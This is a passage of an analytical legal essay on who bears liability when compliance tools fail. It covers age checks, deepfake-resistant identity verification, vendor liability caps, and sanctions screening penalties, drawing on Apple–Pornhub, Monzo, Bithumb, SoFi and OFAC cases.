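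Apple then supplied roughly what Aylo had asked for. With iOS 26.4, it began asking UK users to confirm that they were adults, using a credit card, passport, driving licence or accredited proof-of-age card. The device turned on web filters that block adult sites for children and for adults who did not confirm. On 5 May, Aylo reopened Pornhub to UK visitors on updated iPhones and iPads, but Android and Windows users remained blocked. 404 Media reports that this was the first time Aylo had returned to a market it had left over an age verification law.

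*Pornhub returns to UK, but only for iOS users* (Biometric Update) reports that Aylo called the move a "measured step" and described checks on the device as the most effective approach and the one that best protects privacy. Adults no longer had to show a pornography site their identity documents. In the BBC report *Pornhub to become accessible again for some UK users*, an Ofcom spokesperson accepted that a site could use device-account checks, but only if it was confident of showing that the process was highly effective and could supply the details on demand. Ofcom also repeated that platforms, not device makers, were responsible for keeping children out (Figueiredo, 2026, *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*).

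The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body, objected the next day. Its members sell age checks to websites, and a free check built into every iPhone could take a lot of business from them. AVPA's *Pornhub’s access for Apple users in the UK* (2026) argues that Apple may know an account holder's age but Pornhub does not. Pornhub can't see how Apple checked a visitor, or whether it did. Nothing ties the adult who passed Apple's check to the person now holding the phone. Apple also does not appear to send any signed confirmation that Pornhub could verify. Apple offers developers an age signal, but only for apps. A separate Apple system could in principle carry signed proof of age to websites, with the user's consent, but AVPA saw no sign that Pornhub used it.

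AVPA did not know exactly what information Pornhub received, but inferred that the site was probably relying on signs that the visitor had an updated Apple device with the web filter off. If so, a visitor might be able to fake those signs, and AVPA doubted that such a process could meet Ofcom's criteria of accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness.

The objection about shared devices is weaker than the one about the missing confirmation. A parent who confirms their age on a family iPad and leaves it on the sofa has let a teenager past Apple's check, but a parent who stays logged in to a site has done much the same with the checks that AVPA's members sell. Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness* reports that an Ofcom official told an industry event in 2025 that each provider should assess for itself how often to check again. A site that buys a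 check from a vendor gets an answer about each visitor and can keep a record of it, whereas Pornhub, if AVPA is right, gets a hint about the device and has to guess the rest.

The American reliance clause doesn't apply to age checks, but it offers a useful comparison. Unlike an ordinary vendor, Apple has its own relationship with the user, often one that is years old. On the other conditions, Aylo's position looks weaker than that of a bank relying on a brokerage. The Online Safety Act places the duty to check Pornhub's visitors on Pornhub, not Apple. AVPA also implies that no contract commits Apple to telling Pornhub anything. If so, Apple could presumably change its check in a software update without asking Aylo. Some American states have passed laws that protect developers who rely on an app store's age signal, but Aylo can't invoke such a law in Britain.

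On 23 September 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into Aylo, Pornhub's owner. Ofcom was concerned that Aylo "may not have conducted sufficient due diligence and testing" before it introduced the new process (Sugg, 2026, *Ofcom launches investigation into Pornhub owner Aylo over age verification concerns*). Ofcom is asking whether Aylo used highly effective age assurance, and whether it carried out a suitable assessment of children's access before changing its system. It will not examine how Apple runs its checks. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

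The investigation concerns what Aylo knew and did, and leaves Apple out even though Pornhub's process depends on Apple's check. Aylo could be in breach even if Apple hardly ever makes a mistake. A site that never tested whether Apple's answer reached it intact, for example, would have trouble showing that the whole process worked. On the second question, Aylo could fail even if no child got in, because the duty is to make the assessment before the change.

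Aylo will be able to respond to any provisional findings before a final decision, according to InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026). In its most recent public argument, which is about fairness, Aylo complains that patchy enforcement pushes users towards sites that ignore the rules, as Burt (2026) reports in *Uneven age check enforcement has warped UK’s online adult content market*. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer either of Ofcom's questions. Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

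### What the vendor risks

Apple made no publicly known promise to Aylo, whereas most of an ordinary vendor's legal risk comes from the promises it makes.

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software was used in home security products. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had no racial or gender bias, and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its accuracy and bias claims, and that it had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick the system with a photo or video.

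IntelliVision settled without paying a penalty. The FTC's order bars it from misrepresenting how accurate its software is or how well it detects fakes, and requires it to back any such claim with proper testing. American law already forbade deceptive advertising, so the order mainly makes a second offence more expensive. Breaking an FTC order can bring civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

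Two similar cases followed in 2025. In January accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million to settle FTC allegations that it had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards. The case is relevant here because businesses had bought the tool to comply with the law. In April the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general content. None of the three cases depended on a tool's failure to stop a particular attack, so a vendor that admits its tool misses one deepfake in five faces little risk from this kind of action.

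A vendor's false claim doesn't automatically excuse the buyer. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for security purposes for five years, after the chain had used it to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, even though one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid used the technology voluntarily, so the case sets no standard for mandated controls, but a bank that signs a similar disclaimer would find it hard to explain later why it trusted the tool.

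Disclaimers like that are common in software contracts, as are caps on liability. A typical cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which received 100,000 applications and admitted 210 attackers, had paid its vendor $1.50 per check, or $150,000 over the year. If each false account caused a loss of $5,000, the losses would total $1.05 million, and the bank could recover at most a seventh of that. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, which could reduce the recovery further. The people whom criminals deceived through those accounts have no contract with the vendor.

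Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap on liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a fire alarm company could not rely on its contract to limit its liability if it had been grossly negligent in handling signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper. A vendor that knew a new attack was defeating its tool, but kept returning passes without telling anyone, might also lose the protection of its cap. In England, a business that uses its own standard terms may have to show that a cap is reasonable, but courts are reluctant to set one aside for a large company that had lawyers and agreed to the price.

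Even without the cap, a firm might not be able to pass a regulator's fine on to its vendor. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the law had made the company itself responsible. A court could well take the same view of a bank that tried to recover a money-laundering fine from its software supplier.

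New product liability rules won't fill much of the gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses such as savings lost to a criminal with a falsely opened account.

A buyer's best protection is therefore what it gets into the contract. In their 2023 guidance on third parties, the US banking agencies advise banks to consider whether a proposed cap on the vendor's liability is in proportion to the bank's potential losses. A bank could also ask the vendor to warrant the miss rates measured in the laboratory, to report new attacks within a few days, and to let the bank run its own tests. A large bank may get some of these terms, but a small dating site that signs up online with a credit card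 will get the standard ones.

### Should the party that can best fix the tool pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When a compliance tool fails, that seems to be the vendor, which wrote the software and sees attacks on all its customers, while each customer sees only the attacks on itself.

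Suppose a weakness in one vendor's tool costs each of 100 client firms $40,000 a year, and the vendor could fix it for $1 million. The fix would save $4 million a year, so somebody ought to pay for it. No single client will, because it would spend $1 million to save $40,000 a year. The vendor may not either, since it bears none of the losses. Clients might threaten to leave, but many don't know they have a problem, because a successful impostor looks like any other customer. If the vendor had to bear the losses, it would fix the tool.

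This is a good argument for making vendors pay something, but it is a weak reason to excuse regulated firms, because a firm can often prevent losses that the vendor can't. ABN AMRO could see cash pouring into newly opened accounts, which a company that only compared selfies with passports could not. A firm also chooses the vendor, usually has a say in how strict the settings are, and decides whether a person reviews doubtful cases. If a certificate shifted all the blame to the vendor, firms would have an incentive to buy the cheapest certified tool and to loosen its settings whenever genuine customers complained.

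A vendor held liable might be unable to pay. Criminals can use one weakness against every client at once, so the claims would arrive together and might bankrupt a small company. Larger vendors would raise prices or insure themselves. That might be acceptable, since the price of a weak tool would then reflect the harm it does, but liability could also drive out newer companies that have better methods and less capital.

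Apple is an even harder case. It can clearly improve its own age check more easily than Aylo can, and it could offer websites a signed confirmation. But Apple designed the check for its own filters, and nobody has shown that it agreed to guarantee the ages of Pornhub's visitors. If Apple were liable whenever a website drew the wrong conclusion from its software, it would probably try to stop websites from drawing any conclusions from it, and adults would go back to uploading their passports.

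The case for excusing the firm is strongest where the law limits its choice. France requires platforms to use outside age-check providers instead of building their own, according to the National Law Review. A platform there can still pick a good provider and watch its results, but it would be unfair to blame it for not building a better check itself.

Regulators could keep the duty on the firm and still put more pressure on vendors. A vendor knows before anyone else which attacks have started to work, so a legal duty to warn clients promptly would be easy to meet and would help all of them at once. The Bank Service Company Act has also long allowed US banking agencies to directly examine companies that perform certain services for banks, so examiners can find a weakness before a bank loses money.

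## Identity checks and the "reasonable belief" standard

The central test for identity checks at American banks is whether a bank's procedures enable it to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The wording comes from 31 CFR 1020.220, whose reliance clause protects a bank that trusts a brokerage's check. The full text is in *Customer identification program requirements for banks* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

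### What the American rule requires

Before opening an account, a bank must collect the applicant's name, date of birth, address and an identification number. It then has a reasonable time after opening the account to verify the applicant's identity. It can use a document, such as an unexpired passport, or "non-documentary" methods, such as comparing the applicant's details with a credit bureau's records, checking references with another bank, or contacting the customer. The bank must also plan for harder cases, including customers who never appear in person and customers about whose identity it can't form a reasonable belief. For the latter, its procedures should cover when to refuse or close an account and when to report suspicious activity.

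The "reasonable belief" standard is a duty of care. A bank's procedures have to verify identity only "to the extent reasonable and practicable", and they depend on the bank's size, its customers and the ways it lets people open accounts. According to instructions for bank examiners from the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures American bank deposits, minor weaknesses and technical violations alone do not show that a bank's program is inadequate.

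When U.S. Treasury and the banking agencies adopted the rule in 2003, one commenter called "reasonable belief" too subjective and proposed a standard under which a bank would comply unless it had notice that its identity process was deficient. The agencies replied that the law obliges a bank to verify anyone who opens an account, not only people who look suspicious. Under the commenter's standard, a bank fooled by a flawless deepfake could have defended itself by pointing out that nothing had looked wrong, but the actual rule also requires it to show that its procedures were good enough to justify trusting what it saw.

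Being right about nearly all its customers should not be enough for a bank to meet the test, because a bank that ran no checks could manage that. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 applicants were attackers. If the bank ran no checks and accepted everybody, it would be right about 99% of its customers. With a tool that missed 40% of the attackers and rejected 3% of genuine applicants, it would accept 96,430 people, including 400 impostors, and be right about 99.6% of them. The share of correctly identified customers hardly distinguishes a poor check from none, so an examiner has to look at the procedures themselves.

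### When the document or selfie may be generated

In 2003, most commenters on the subject told the agencies that banks had no way to authenticate documents. The agencies agreed that a bank need not establish whether a document was validly issued. Banks can generally rely on government-issued identification, but if a document shows "obvious indications of fraud", the bank must consider that in deciding whether it can form a reasonable belief.

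This seems generous to a bank fooled by a generated passport, since a good forgery has no obvious flaws. But the agencies also encouraged banks to use several methods, especially when they can't examine original documents, as when customers sign up by phone app. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* repeated the advice in 2004, citing the availability of counterfeit documents. Because this is only encouragement, a bank that relies on one document isn't automatically in breach. But the rule does require procedures that reflect the bank's risks. Convincing forgeries are a much greater risk now than in 2003, so a check that supported a reasonable belief then may not support one today.

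What counts as obvious also depends on how the image is checked. If a bank's tool flags an image as probably generated, the bank has a plain warning even if a person would see nothing wrong. Suppose the bank in the example above treated the tool's rejections as warnings instead of refusing those applicants. It would have 3,570 warnings, 600 of them about attackers. About one in six flagged applicants would be an impostor, compared with one in 240 of the rest. A bank that opened accounts for flagged applicants without checking further would have trouble arguing that its belief about their identities was reasonable.

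The rule doesn't mention selfies, face matching or liveness detection, but many banks use a selfie check to connect a remote applicant to a document. A database search can't replace that check, because a real person's stolen details will match the records. Contacting the customer can work better if the bank uses a phone number or address that didn't come from the application. The bank can also open the account but restrict it until it has finished checking. Treasury noted in 2003 that banks commonly did this by limiting the number or value of transactions.

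A bank must keep a description of the documents it relied on, its other checks and their results, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. It need not keep copies of the documents, though FinCEN allows this and mentions that copies can help in investigating fraud. Storing only descriptions saves space and protects customers' privacy, but a bank that does so can't run old images through a better detector when it learns of a new attack.

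### The 2026 answers on digital credentials

On 8 September 2026, FinCEN and four banking agencies published answers to questions about verifiable digital credentials, such as mobile driving licences (NCUA, 2026). The issuer of such a credential digitally signs the data about a person and ties it to one device, and the holder unlocks it with a PIN, a face or a fingerprint.

A signed credential avoids much of the difficulty of judging images. A state's licensing agency signs the data with a secret key, and the bank's software checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, a criminal can't produce the signature, even if they can generate a perfect picture of a licence.

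The agencies neither require nor forbid banks to accept these credentials. A bank may treat one as government identification if it is unexpired, shows nationality or residence, and has a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank must have the technology to read the credential, and its written program must allow its use.

A bank can generally rely on a government-issued credential, but if the credential shows indications of fraud, the bank must consider them in deciding whether it can form a reasonable belief. The agencies no longer say "obvious" indications, as they did in 2003. It is hard to argue that this change requires banks to look harder for fraud, because the agencies state that their answers neither change existing requirements nor create new supervisory expectations. Omitting the word also makes technical sense, because the likely sign of a fraudulent credential is a digital signature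 that fails verification, which software can detect but a person cannot see.

The agencies don't tell a bank to refuse every customer whose credential raises a warning. A signature can fail for an innocent reason, such as an out-of-date list of keys at the bank. A sensible bank would try again, or ask for the physical licence and contact the customer another way. If it ignored the failure, it could not tell an examiner what its belief about the customer's identity was based on.

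An impostor can still get past a check that relies on signed credentials in two ways. A thief who has both the phone and the PIN can use the victim's credential. An impostor might also use a deepfake to get the state to issue a credential to the wrong phone, since some states enrol people remotely by comparing a selfie with the photograph on file. The deepfake would then have defeated the state's check, and a bank that saw no sign of fraud would have a strong defence.

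A private company's credential gives a bank less protection. The bank must make sure the company uses the same level of authentication as the bank would, a condition the agencies had already set for digital certificates in 2004. If a company sells a reusable digital identity based on one selfie, the bank has to ask how good that selfie check was.

The September answers do not mention generative AI. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID* (2026) reports that a financial industry group had published a report in March on how policymakers could help firms defend their identity checks against generative AI. The answers help with customers who hold a mobile licence. For everyone else, an American bank still has to infer from general wording how good its selfie check must be.

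### The European and British rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA) gives European banks more specific instructions in its 2022 guidelines on remote onboarding, which have applied since October 2023. When no employee takes part in the check, the bank should make sure the customer takes the photo or video during the session, run liveness detection, and use strong and reliable algorithms to match the face with the document.

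Under the guidelines, a bank should also test a tool before adopting it and monitor it afterwards. An increase in fraud attempts should prompt a review. If the bank finds that the tool has failed, it should recheck any customers who may have been affected. Where the risk justifies it, the bank should add at least one further control, such as a first payment from an account in the customer's own name at another regulated bank, a phone call, or a letter.

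An American examiner would have to argue that a bank can't form a reasonable belief without liveness detection, whereas a European supervisor can point to the guideline that calls for it. But the guidelines set no maximum error rate, so a European bank can still argue that its liveness detection was good enough.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will probably move banks away from selfie checks. It lets a firm verify a customer either from an identity document or by electronic identification that meets EU security standards. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), a new EU body, is responsible for drafting the detailed standards. A 2025 consultation draft from the European Banking Authority (EBA) made electronic identification the normal method for remote customers. It allowed a remote check of an ordinary document only where electronic identification was unavailable or the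 firm could not reasonably expect the customer to provide it. If the final standards keep this order of preference, a European bank that offers only a selfie check will need to explain why it didn't use a stronger method.

The EU's AI Act does little here. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the Act has a large gap in its rules on identity verification. Its list of high-risk biometric systems excludes software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, and its duty to label deepfakes won't deter criminals. But the EU regulates these checks through its money-laundering rules, so the gap is smaller than the AI Act alone suggests.

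In Britain, the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a firm to verify a customer's identity using a reliable source independent of the customer. An electronic identification process can count as such a source if it is secure from fraud and misuse and gives an appropriate level of assurance that the person is who they claim to be. An applicant's selfie and document image come from the applicant, so the independence has to come from the process that tests them. If that process is easy to fool, a firm will struggle to argue that it is secure from misuse.

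The UK also certifies digital identity services through a government-backed scheme, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put on a statutory footing. New guidance in 2026 was meant to help financial firms, but *UK financial services face AML enforcement, certification confusion double-whammy* (Burt, 2026) reports that it raised questions about certification, levels of assurance, and how it fits with the Financial Conduct Authority's position. The uncertainty over levels matters because a service can check identities at several levels of confidence. A certificate helps a firm show that its provider has a sound process, but the firm still has to show that the level it bought suited the customer's risk.

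### Monzo's dropped address check

The fullest public account of a regulator judging a selfie check is the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), in which no deepfake appears. It fined Monzo, a British app-based bank, £21,091,300, reduced from £30,130,475 because the bank agreed to settle early.

Monzo used to check an applicant's selfie video against a photo document, and their name, date of birth and address against credit agency records. In early 2019, it stopped requiring the second check to open an account. It had concluded that failing the address check was not a reliable sign of criminal intent, because about 20% of its existing current account customers had failed it. But 47% of the customers it then considered higher risk had also failed, more than twice that rate, so Monzo had evidence that the check was useful.

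After Monzo stopped checking addresses, people opened accounts using addresses such as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office. The FCA accepted that dropping the check did not contradict the official guidance at the time. It still counted the decision as a weakness, because Monzo's policy was to serve only UK residents and without the check it could no longer tell whether customers lived there. A firm can therefore run every check the guidance expects and still be criticised for failing to enforce its own limits.

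The FCA also found that Monzo had failed to stop people from opening several accounts. A reviewer appointed at the FCA's request found 4,213 active customers whom Monzo had signed up more than once, 36 of them more than four times. Two had new accounts marked "No Risk Identified" even though Monzo had closed their earlier accounts over financial crime concerns.

Most of these findings fell under a rule that requires firms to take reasonable steps to manage risk, which is a duty of care. The FCA also enforced a restriction that was close to a duty of result. From August 2020, it barred Monzo from accepting applications from high-risk customers, and by June 2022 Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of that restriction. Monzo's good intentions could affect the size of the fine, but not whether it had broken the rule.

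Monzo could not rely on an old favourable review either. In 2016, an outside consultant had judged its policies adequate for a bank of its size and complexity, but Monzo then grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. The consultant's finding, like a laboratory certificate, applied to conditions that no longer existed.

### Crypto exchanges in South Korea

In March 2026, South Korea's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), which enforces the country's money-laundering rules, penalised the crypto exchange Bithumb for about 6.65 million violations. *Top 5 Biggest IDV Incidents of Q1 2026* (Dunets, 2026), a post on the Regula blog, reports that about 3.55 million were failures in verifying customers. In another 3.04 million cases, Bithumb let people trade before it finished checking them. Most of the rest were transfers to and from unregistered foreign exchanges.

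An attacker would not have needed generative AI to get past Bithumb's identity checks. Bithumb had accepted blurred identity documents and documents with some details hidden. It passed customers whose address fields were blank, and when it was due to verify people again, it reused the documents from their original sign-up. It also approved driving licences without an encrypted serial number that the FIU considered necessary for testing whether a licence was genuine.

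The FIU announced a fine of 36.8 billion won, about $25 million, against Bithumb and a six-month partial suspension that blocked new customers from moving crypto in or out. It also reprimanded the chief executive. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb fined 37 billion won, faces 6-month biz suspension* reports that Bithumb had ten days to respond before the fine became final. A court put the suspension on hold at the end of April, according to Financial News' *Bithumb Breathes a Sigh of Relief* (2026).

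Another exchange, Upbit, had already won a case against the FIU. On 9 April 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the FIU's three-month partial suspension of Dunamu, which runs Upbit. That case mainly concerned transfers to unregistered foreign exchanges. Korean law allows a suspension only if the firm acted intentionally or with gross negligence, but the FIU can impose an ordinary fine for a violation alone.

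Financial News' *Dunamu Wins Lawsuit to Overturn Business Suspension* (2026) reports that the court did not think Dunamu's monitoring could have blocked every unregistered exchange. But Dunamu had taken its own measures without specific guidance from the authorities. The judges held that a firm isn't grossly negligent merely because its measures later prove insufficient, according to Financial News' *Court Sides With Dunamu in FIU Sanction Case* (2026).

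That ruling would help a bank fooled by a deepfake only a little. The FIU has appealed, and the ruling did not depend on an identity check having been defeated. Gross negligence is also much worse than ordinary carelessness, so a bank could lack a reasonable belief about its customers without having been grossly negligent.

A third exchange, Coinone, is now making the same argument. The FIU partially suspended it for three months and fined it 5.2 billion won for about 90,000 violations. *코인원 "두나무도 영업정지 처분 취소 받아"…法 "두나무 2심 지켜보겠다"* (임, 2026) reports on a hearing on 25 November, where Coinone's lawyer said that a wallet's address doesn't reveal its owner, and that only about 0.23% of roughly a million small transfers to unidentified wallets turned out to involve unregistered exchanges. The FIU's lawyer replied that Coinone had let the transfers through simply because it couldn't identify the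 recipients, and questioned whether a firm needs guidance before it must obey a duty. The judges will watch Dunamu's appeal, and the next hearing is on 17 February 2027.

The FIU's reply is a good answer to a bank that says it couldn't tell whether a selfie was real. Under the American rule, a bank that can't form a reasonable belief has to follow its procedures for that situation rather than open the account anyway. But Coinone's figures support the worry that strict rules would stop too many legitimate transactions. If it had blocked all the unidentified transfers, it would have stopped more than 400 harmless ones for every one to an unregistered exchange.

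### Automated approval at American brokers

American brokerage firms must meet almost the same reasonable belief test as banks. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them, has punished two firms over largely automated approval. In 2021, it fined Robinhood $57 million for a range of failings, including approving more than 5.5 million accounts between 2016 and 2018 through a flawed and mostly automated identity process. Robinhood's own system had flagged some of those accounts for possible fraud.

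In late 2018 and early 2019, SoFi Securities' automated process approved about 800 accounts for people using stolen or invented identities, who then used the new accounts to take about $8.6 million from accounts at other institutions. FINRA fined SoFi $1.1 million in 2024. Although SoFi had been deceived, FINRA found that its process was not reasonably designed to verify who the applicants were.

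| Firm and regulator | Identity failing | Penalty | Deceived, or no proper check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, FINRA, 2021 | Automated approval, even of flagged accounts | $57 million, for this and other failings | Ignored its own warnings |
| SoFi Securities, FINRA, 2024 | Automated approval of stolen and invented identities | $1.1 million | Deceived, but by way of a weak check |
| Monzo, FCA, 2025 | No address check; poor control of duplicate accounts | £21.1 million, for these and other failings | Had dropped the check |
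| Bithumb, FIU, 2026 | Unreadable or incomplete documents accepted | 36.8 billion won and a partial suspension, now on hold | No proper check |

No regulator in these cases punished a firm because AI had beaten a check that otherwise worked. The SoFi case comes closest, but FINRA objected to the design of SoFi's check, and the frauds happened before convincing deepfakes were cheap to make. The cases therefore show how regulators treat firms with weak checks, and are only indirect evidence of how they would treat a firm with a good one.

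Regulators may not have had time to decide cases about deepfakes yet. FINRA took about five years to punish SoFi, and the FCA issued its notice three years after Monzo's last breach. At that pace, regulators would decide cases about attacks in 2025 between about 2028 and 2030. A successful impostor is also hard to find, and a regulator that finds one may conclude that the bank took reasonable care and publish nothing. An absence of penalties is therefore weak evidence that regulators would forgive a fooled bank.

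### ABN AMRO under these tests

The fine that the Dutch central bank (DNB) imposed on ABN AMRO doesn't fill the gap, because it had nothing to do with selfies. DNB illustrated its findings with five files on high-risk customers, which contained warning signs such as large cash withdrawals, payments involving high-risk countries, and possible evasion of sanctions against Russia. ABN AMRO often accepted customers' explanations without independently verifying them, and closed investigations while essential information was missing. DNB cut the fine from €10 million to €8.5 million because ABN AMRO accepted the findings.

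The American rule wouldn't govern the deepfake accounts, which were opened in the Netherlands, but it is a useful test of the bank's conduct. Under the 2003 advice, the bank should have been looking for another way to verify identity because it couldn't examine the original documents.

ABN AMRO may have had a check that didn't depend on images in the one-cent payment it originally required. If that payment had to come from an existing account in the applicant's name, an impostor would have needed access to such an account, and an edited photograph would not have helped. The EBA lists this kind of payment among its additional controls. If ABN AMRO had dropped the payment by 2025, it had given up that check, much as Monzo did with its address check, and would need a good reason.

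Nobody outside the bank knows whether its app had liveness detection. If it did not, the bank fell short of the EBA guidelines. If it did, the bank could argue that it followed them, both in using liveness detection and in going back and finding the other accounts once it discovered the fraud.

Even then, the bank would have to explain why it hadn't connected the applications sooner. The FCA criticised Monzo for failing to spot duplicate customers in ordinary conditions, and one man with dozens of accounts is a more extreme case of the same problem. ABN AMRO could partly answer that European privacy law restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, so searching every new face against all existing customers might have been unlawful. But that wouldn't explain why the bank failed to notice dozens of applications from the same phone, if he used only one.

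## Sanctions and money-laundering screening

A bank fooled by an impostor can usually defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but if the impostor is on an American sanctions list, care is no defence to the violation itself. Anti-money-laundering screening serves both the duty of reasonable care and the strict sanctions duty, often with the same software.

Screening software checks the names of customers and payees against a sanctions list. Because names vary in spelling and alphabet, it scores how similar two names are and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. It also monitors transactions and raises an alert when a payment doesn't fit what the bank knows about the customer. Staff usually decide what to do about an alert. Under American law, a bank can be liable for dealing with listed people even if it took care to avoid it, but it only has to take reasonable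 care to detect money laundering.

### How OFAC sets a penalty

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US sanctions and publishes the main list of sanctioned parties. A firm that does business with a listed person commits a civil violation even if it had no reason to know the person was listed. A criminal conviction requires wilfulness. If a listed arms dealer opened a bank account with a deepfake and an innocent tenant's passport, every payment the bank handled for the dealer could be a violation, even though the tenant's name was not on the list.

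A company's care affects how OFAC responds to an apparent violation. Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, OFAC can close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, or make a formal finding of violation without a fine. If it decides on a fine, it sets the base amount according to whether the case is egregious and whether the company voluntarily disclosed the apparent violation.

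One question is whether the violation was egregious. According to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*, OFAC gives substantial weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly, whether it knew of the conduct, how much the violation harmed the aims of the sanctions, and the firm's characteristics. Recklessness and awareness count most. A bank whose well-maintained tool missed a skilful fake should do well on both.

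The other factor is whether the firm reported the violation itself before OFAC learned of it from elsewhere. The firm gets no credit for self-reporting if another bank blocked the payment and had to report it. When OFAC adopted the guidelines in 2009, it explained that self-reporting would cut the starting penalty by at least half compared with a similar case the firm did not report.

The two answers determine the base penalty. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was $377,700 in 2025. For a single payment of $40,000, the base penalties are as follows.

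| | Firm reported the violation | Firm did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value: $20,000 | Amount from a schedule: $50,000 |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum: $188,850 | Statutory maximum: $377,700 |

The schedule in effect rounds a transaction's value up to a fixed amount, so a payment between $25,000 and $50,000 counts as $50,000.

OFAC then adjusts the base penalty. A first violation generally brings a reduction of up to 25%, and a firm that did not report itself but cooperated substantially can expect a reduction of 25% to 40%. OFAC also considers whether the firm had a compliance program suited to its risks at the time of the violation, and how adequate it was, but sets no fixed percentage for a good program.

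The program can matter more when OFAC sets the base penalty. OFAC explained in its 2019 framework that an effective program may influence whether it calls a case egregious. In the example, a finding that the case is not egregious lowers the base penalty from $377,700 to $50,000, a larger cut than any later reduction could achieve. A good program also makes the bank more likely to find the payment and report it first, which would lower the base to $20,000.

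### Apple's missed match

In 2019 Apple agreed to pay $466,912 after its sanctions screening tool missed SIS, a Slovenian software company, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). SIS had been an App Store developer since 2008. On 24 February 2015 OFAC listed SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, under its sanctions on drug traffickers. Apple screened its developers against the new entries the same day.

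The tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, although the ending is only the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". The address in Apple's records also matched the one OFAC had published. Apple had Stjepanovic's full name as the account's administrator, but it screened only people recorded as developers. SIS then transferred its apps to two other companies, one of them founded days after the listing, and Apple did no further screening. Apple found SIS in February 2017, after improving the tool, but kept paying one of the other companies for months.

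Customers had spent $1,152,868 on the apps, and the statutory maximum penalty was $74,331,860. Because OFAC judged the case not egregious and Apple had reported it, the base penalty was half the value of the sales, or $576,434. It would have been about $37 million if OFAC had judged the case egregious. OFAC then reduced the $576,434 by 19%, citing among other things Apple's clean record over the previous five years and its prompt answers to questions.

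OFAC also found that Apple's failures showed "reckless disregard" for sanctions requirements. That is hard to reconcile with its decision that the case was not egregious, since recklessness is one of the weightiest factors. The result suggests that a firm can make serious mistakes and still fall in the lowest penalty category in the table if it reports itself.

*Apple's Lesson*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, blames over-reliance on screening technology. But a change of capitals could defeat Apple's tool, so the case is weak evidence of how OFAC would treat a firm that relied on a good one. Apple's case resembles a 2018 one involving Cobham, a defence and aerospace supplier, as the trade newsletter Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020) pointed out. Cobham had screened a Russian buyer that belonged to a listed arms maker. It had set its third-party software to find partial matches,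 but the software returned only entries that contained every word of the search, so it found no match. Cobham's reliance on the vendor was easier to excuse than Apple's carelessness, but it had still committed a violation and paid $87,507.

### A reasonably designed program

American money-laundering law doesn't make a bank liable for every criminal payment it misses. A bank must run a program that includes controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for these programs in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), which covers eleven kinds of business, including banks, casinos and dealers in precious metals. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

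Under the proposal, a firm must establish a program and then maintain it. Establishing a program includes designing controls that can reasonably be expected to find and reduce the firm's risks. Maintaining it means carrying it out "in all material respects". Regulators could act against any bank that had not properly established a program. If a bank had properly established one, they could take major action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, not for isolated, technical or immaterial lapses.

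FinCEN's examples of serious failures include consistently ignoring warnings and running monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transaction. TD Bank's American business, which pleaded guilty in October 2024 after leaving about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, would clearly qualify. One small laundering ring missed by a tool that worked as designed would probably not justify major action.

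A bank with an ageing tool could lose this protection. FinCEN would require firms to update their risk assessments promptly after any change, including one outside the firm, that they know or have reason to know significantly alters their risks. If a bank fails to adapt its program, FinCEN may treat the program as no longer properly established, and the higher threshold doesn't apply. Suppose a bank buys a good monitoring tool in 2026, and by 2028 FinCEN has issued several warnings about a laundering method that the tool can't detect. If the bank has changed nothing, a regulator can call the program badly designed, and the bank can't dismiss the resulting misses as isolated lapses.

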